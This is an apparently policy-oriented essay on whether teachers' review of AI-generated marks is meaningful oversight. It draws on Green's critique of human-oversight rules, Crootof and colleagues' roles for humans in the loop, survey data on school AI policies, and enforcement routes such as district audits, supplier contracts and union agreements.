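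A large district could at least estimate how many teachers have used a personal chatbot account for marking, without identifying any of them. Each teacher privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully. If 390 of 600 teachers answer yes, about 300 of them did so because of the coin. The remaining 90 are 30 per cent of the 300 who answered truthfully, so the estimate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 22 to 38 per cent. In a school with 60 teachers, the range would be about 6 to 54 per cent, which is too wide to be useful.

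### Green's case against oversight rules

The rewritten clause relies on a teacher who reads the essay being able to correct the software. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such rules depend on abilities that people mostly lack. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and sorted them by their approach to human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

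In Green's view, none of these approaches works reliably. An institution can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. US judges, for example, have often overruled recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score.

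"Meaningful" oversight usually means reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that many of those judges could already disagree, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training.

Green also objects that oversight rules make bad tools look acceptable. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics worried about its limits. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Similarly, a school could advertise its marking tool as more consistent than teachers, then blame the teacher who approved a wrong mark.

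Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin court ruling on risk scores in sentencing. The court allowed judges to use the scores, but defended the sentence under appeal by saying it would have been the same without one. Green asks why anyone should use a score that must never change the outcome. The same question applies to the strict reading of JCQ's coursework rule, under which a teacher's mark must not depend on the AI's. It is easier to answer for marking than for sentencing, because the tool can still write up comments or prompt a second reading.

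Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody can check such a prediction when it is made, and an algorithm may well predict better than a judge. A teacher checking an AI's mark has the essay and the mark scheme in front of her, so she is in a better position to spot a mistake. At-risk flags and predictions of readiness for a higher set are much closer to Green's cases, so human review of them is likely to be weaker.

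### What a required person is for

Three US law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), give the fullest reply in *Humans in the Loop*. They agree that adding a person does not automatically combine the strengths of human and machine, and that people often take the blame for design failures. But they identify nine reasons for involving a person, and accuracy is only part of the list. Seven of the nine apply fairly directly to marking.

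| Role | What the teacher does | Does an unread approval achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Replaces the wrong 11 with a 15 | No |
| Justificatory | Gives the student reasons for the mark | No |
| Dignitary | Treats the student as someone whose work deserves a reader | No |
| Accountability | Answers for a mistake | Only in name |
| Friction | Slows the release of marks, so that faults can come to light | Slightly |
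| Stand-in | Serves as proof that a person took part | Yes, misleadingly |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job for a person | Yes |

Crootof and colleagues write that policymakers rarely specify which role they want the human to play, which makes it impossible to tell whether the person is succeeding. A school could fix this by stating the role in one sentence at the top of the clause. If teachers are there to correct errors, the school should plant some and check whether teachers catch them. If they are there to explain marks to students, the school should ask them to explain some.

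People can also use facts that a tool lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that assesses the risk of a medical treatment and assumes blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Similarly, a teacher may know that a student missed the lessons an essay depends on. That should affect her comments and whether she moves the student down a set, but probably not a mark for the quality of the essay.

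Their evidence that people correct errors is mixed. Michigan used an automated system to detect unemployment-benefit fraud, and a later audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44 per cent when a person reviewed them. Review may have prevented many false accusations, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. But Green could fairly cite the 44 per cent as a reason not to have used the system at all.

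Accountability is the stronger part of the reply. Participants interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, wanted named people to remain responsible. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary "called out something completely different". If the social worker hadn't read it, the client might have got the wrong care plan. This is one anecdote, and nobody can count the summaries that people didn't read. But it shows that people with the right knowledge can catch a serious error if they read the output.

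### What the evidence since 2022 adds

Newer research supports Green's doubts about human review but does not show that it is useless. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments with 370 results. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising for creating content and for tasks that people do better than the AI.

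This comparison is a strict test. Suppose teachers alone get 90 per cent of marks right, a tool gets 80 per cent, and teachers reviewing the tool's marks get 86 per cent. The review makes the tool more accurate, but teachers marking alone are still better. A school that was going to use the tool anyway should add the review, while a school that could have teachers mark unaided should consider not using the tool.

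The Greek experiment on wrong marks leads to the same conclusion. Teachers left about half or more of each error in place, which supports Green. But they removed the rest, so students with those wrong marks would have got fairer ones than if nobody had checked them.

Relins and Birks think general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, makes Green's problem worse. A narrow tool gives a score with a known error rate and the person adds context, but a chatbot writes the whole analysis, so the person has to redo it to check it properly. They conclude that for many such tasks, AI can't both save a lot of time and be meaningfully overseen, and they call the usual promise of both "incoherent".

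This argument is about half right for essays. A teacher has to read an essay to check its mark properly, but a mark is a number, so the school can still compare it with agreed human marks, even if a chatbot produced it. The argument applies better to comments, which are more open-ended, unless the chatbot only expands the teacher's own notes, because then she already knows what the comments are supposed to mean.

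### Testing before adopting

Green would instead require an institution to publish a written justification before it uses an algorithm, covering whether the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the tool is. A use that violates basic rights would be prohibited however good the oversight was. Where people and software would work together, the institution would also have to run experiments showing that people can oversee the tool and that their decisions improve. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and monitoring would continue after adoption.

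Under this approach, a school would let software mark quizzes, which need hardly any discretion, but teachers would mark essays on their own unless trials showed that seeing the tool's suggestions helped them. The school would not use an unreliable detector to decide misconduct cases, even with a teacher's approval.

Menard suggests that school boards run a pilot before approving wider use of AI and show families the evidence, including how much preparation it took. A department could run a modest version in about 17 hours by comparing the tool's output with a reference set and then planting errors to see whether teachers catch them.

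Green's example of public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval at a public meeting. School boards already hold similar meetings, but it is less certain that they would examine a marking tool closely. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of 18 US state committees on AI and found that the reports emphasised benefits and tended to discuss risks only briefly and vaguely. A board that knows little about AI could readily approve a weak pilot.

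Approval also goes out of date. Relins and Birks point out that a decision about one version of a model can't be assumed to hold for later versions, and they want an independent body with the power to require new evaluations. In the meantime, they would pause general-purpose AI in police operations. A similar pause in schools seems excessive for drafting comments on homework, but reasonable for placing pupils in sets until someone has tested the tool.

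### How many schools have a policy, and who knows about it

Many teachers have no AI policy to follow or don't know of one. In Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026), the June release of the NPR poll, 33 per cent of US teachers said their school had a formal policy on students' use of AI, and 23 per cent said it had one on teachers' use. Just over half said that their school had offered no guidance or that they were unsure what the guidance was. Yet 44 per cent said their school provided AI software for teachers, so schools appear nearly twice as likely to give teachers AI tools as to have a formal policy on how teachers use them.

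The question about policies offered only "yes" and "no", so some teachers who said no may have had a policy they didn't know about. This makes little difference to enforcement, because people rarely follow rules they have never seen. Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* (2026) reports that Gallup found about eight in ten teachers had received no formal guidance on using AI in their work.

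Students know even less. The Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, according to its press release. *Is Your School's Approach to AI Too Flexible?* (Arnett, 2026) notes that only 22 per cent said they had received guidance on their school's AI policy, though 86 per cent had used AI in the previous school year. Education Week (2026) describes two later surveys that also found teenagers were not getting the guidance they wanted.

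A formal policy may settle very little. The College Board, which runs the SAT, found that nearly half of high schools leave decisions about students' AI use to individual teachers or departments, even where a policy exists. None of these surveys shows how many policies require a teacher to review marks given by AI, or how many define "review".

### Formal policy or flexible guidelines

Arnett argues for formal policy, which usually needs a school board's approval, over guidelines, which a committee or head can issue. Staff and students tend to treat guidelines as temporary, and frequent changes are hard to follow. Arnett describes a student whose English teacher never mentions AI, whose maths teacher shows the class how to use it, and whose social studies teacher bans it but seems to have written the test with it. A baseline rule would help, such as a ban on using AI for any assignment unless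 the teacher expressly allows it.

School leaders who prefer guidelines want to be able to adapt. Nick McGurk, an assistant principal whose school had no formal guidance, told Prothero that leaders wanted to avoid "knee-jerk" reactions and hear first from the people who are supposed to advise them. The wait left some teachers at the school feeling lost. But a board that approves a particular tool in September may be slow to react if an update makes its marking harsher in January.

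A formal policy can also encourage teachers to use AI. Gallup found that 69 per cent of teachers with formal guidance on making student materials with AI said the guidance encouraged them to do so, compared with 51 per cent of those with informal guidance.

Arnett proposes putting whatever safety or academic integrity requires into the policy and adding guidelines for detail. For AI marks, the board could approve the named decision-maker, the record, the termly sample and the rule on provisional marks, which should all outlast any one product. The list of approved tools and the sample size could go in an appendix that staff can change quickly. "Teachers should think critically about AI output" belongs in the guidelines, because nobody could show that a teacher had broken it.

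### Who can make a school follow its policy

A policy also needs someone with a reason to enforce it. A head who bought a marking tool to save time has little reason to find out that teachers are approving its marks without reading them.

| Lever | What it can secure | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rules | Names, records and the order of marking | The school checks itself, and private use stays hidden |
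| Supplier contracts | Logs, hidden suggestions, notice of model changes | One school has little bargaining power |
| District audit | Comparable tests across many schools | It needs trained staff and access to records |
| Inspection | A reason for heads to keep records in order | Visits are occasional and favour paperwork |
| Union agreements | Time for review, limits on using logs in appraisal | Students have no seat at the table |
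| Complaints | A new mark for the student who complains | They miss generous marks and students who don't know the rules |

District audits have the most unused potential, because a district can pool results from several schools to estimate more precisely how many errors teachers catch. If ten schools with the same tool each planted 40 errors and teachers caught 65 per cent of them overall, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 60 to 70 per cent, compared with 50 to 78 per cent for one school. An outside auditor would also have less reason than a school would to choose easy errors.

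No school district or education ministry appears to have published an audit of how well teachers check AI marks. Massachusetts has people rescore a sample of computer-marked essays, but this measures the computer's accuracy rather than how well teachers check it. In the UK, Samson and Pothong (2025), in *A learning curve?*, found that schools choosing classroom technology lacked independent guidance and relied too much on marketing. They see a case for an expert body to evaluate and audit AI products for schools. Such a body could test a tool once for thousands of schools, but each school would still have to test how well its own reviewers check the tool's output.

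Supplier contracts are the best way to get the records that every other means of enforcement depends on, and schools can bargain for them together. According to a news summary that Education Week ran beside Arnett's article, Anthropic agreed to safeguards that a teachers' union had demanded for Claude for Teachers, and to allow districts more contract protections for privacy and safety. The summary doesn't mention human review, but a union or a group of districts could ask for logs and hidden marks in the same way.

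Unions are also well placed to secure time for teachers to review AI marks, which a policy can demand but cannot create. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green made a similar point about people who oversee automated decisions at technology companies, who have many cases and a tight schedule. An agreement could cap how many AI marks a teacher reviews each week and set aside hours for the reviews in her timetable. Anyone with the timetable and the gradebook could then check whether the school had kept to the agreement.
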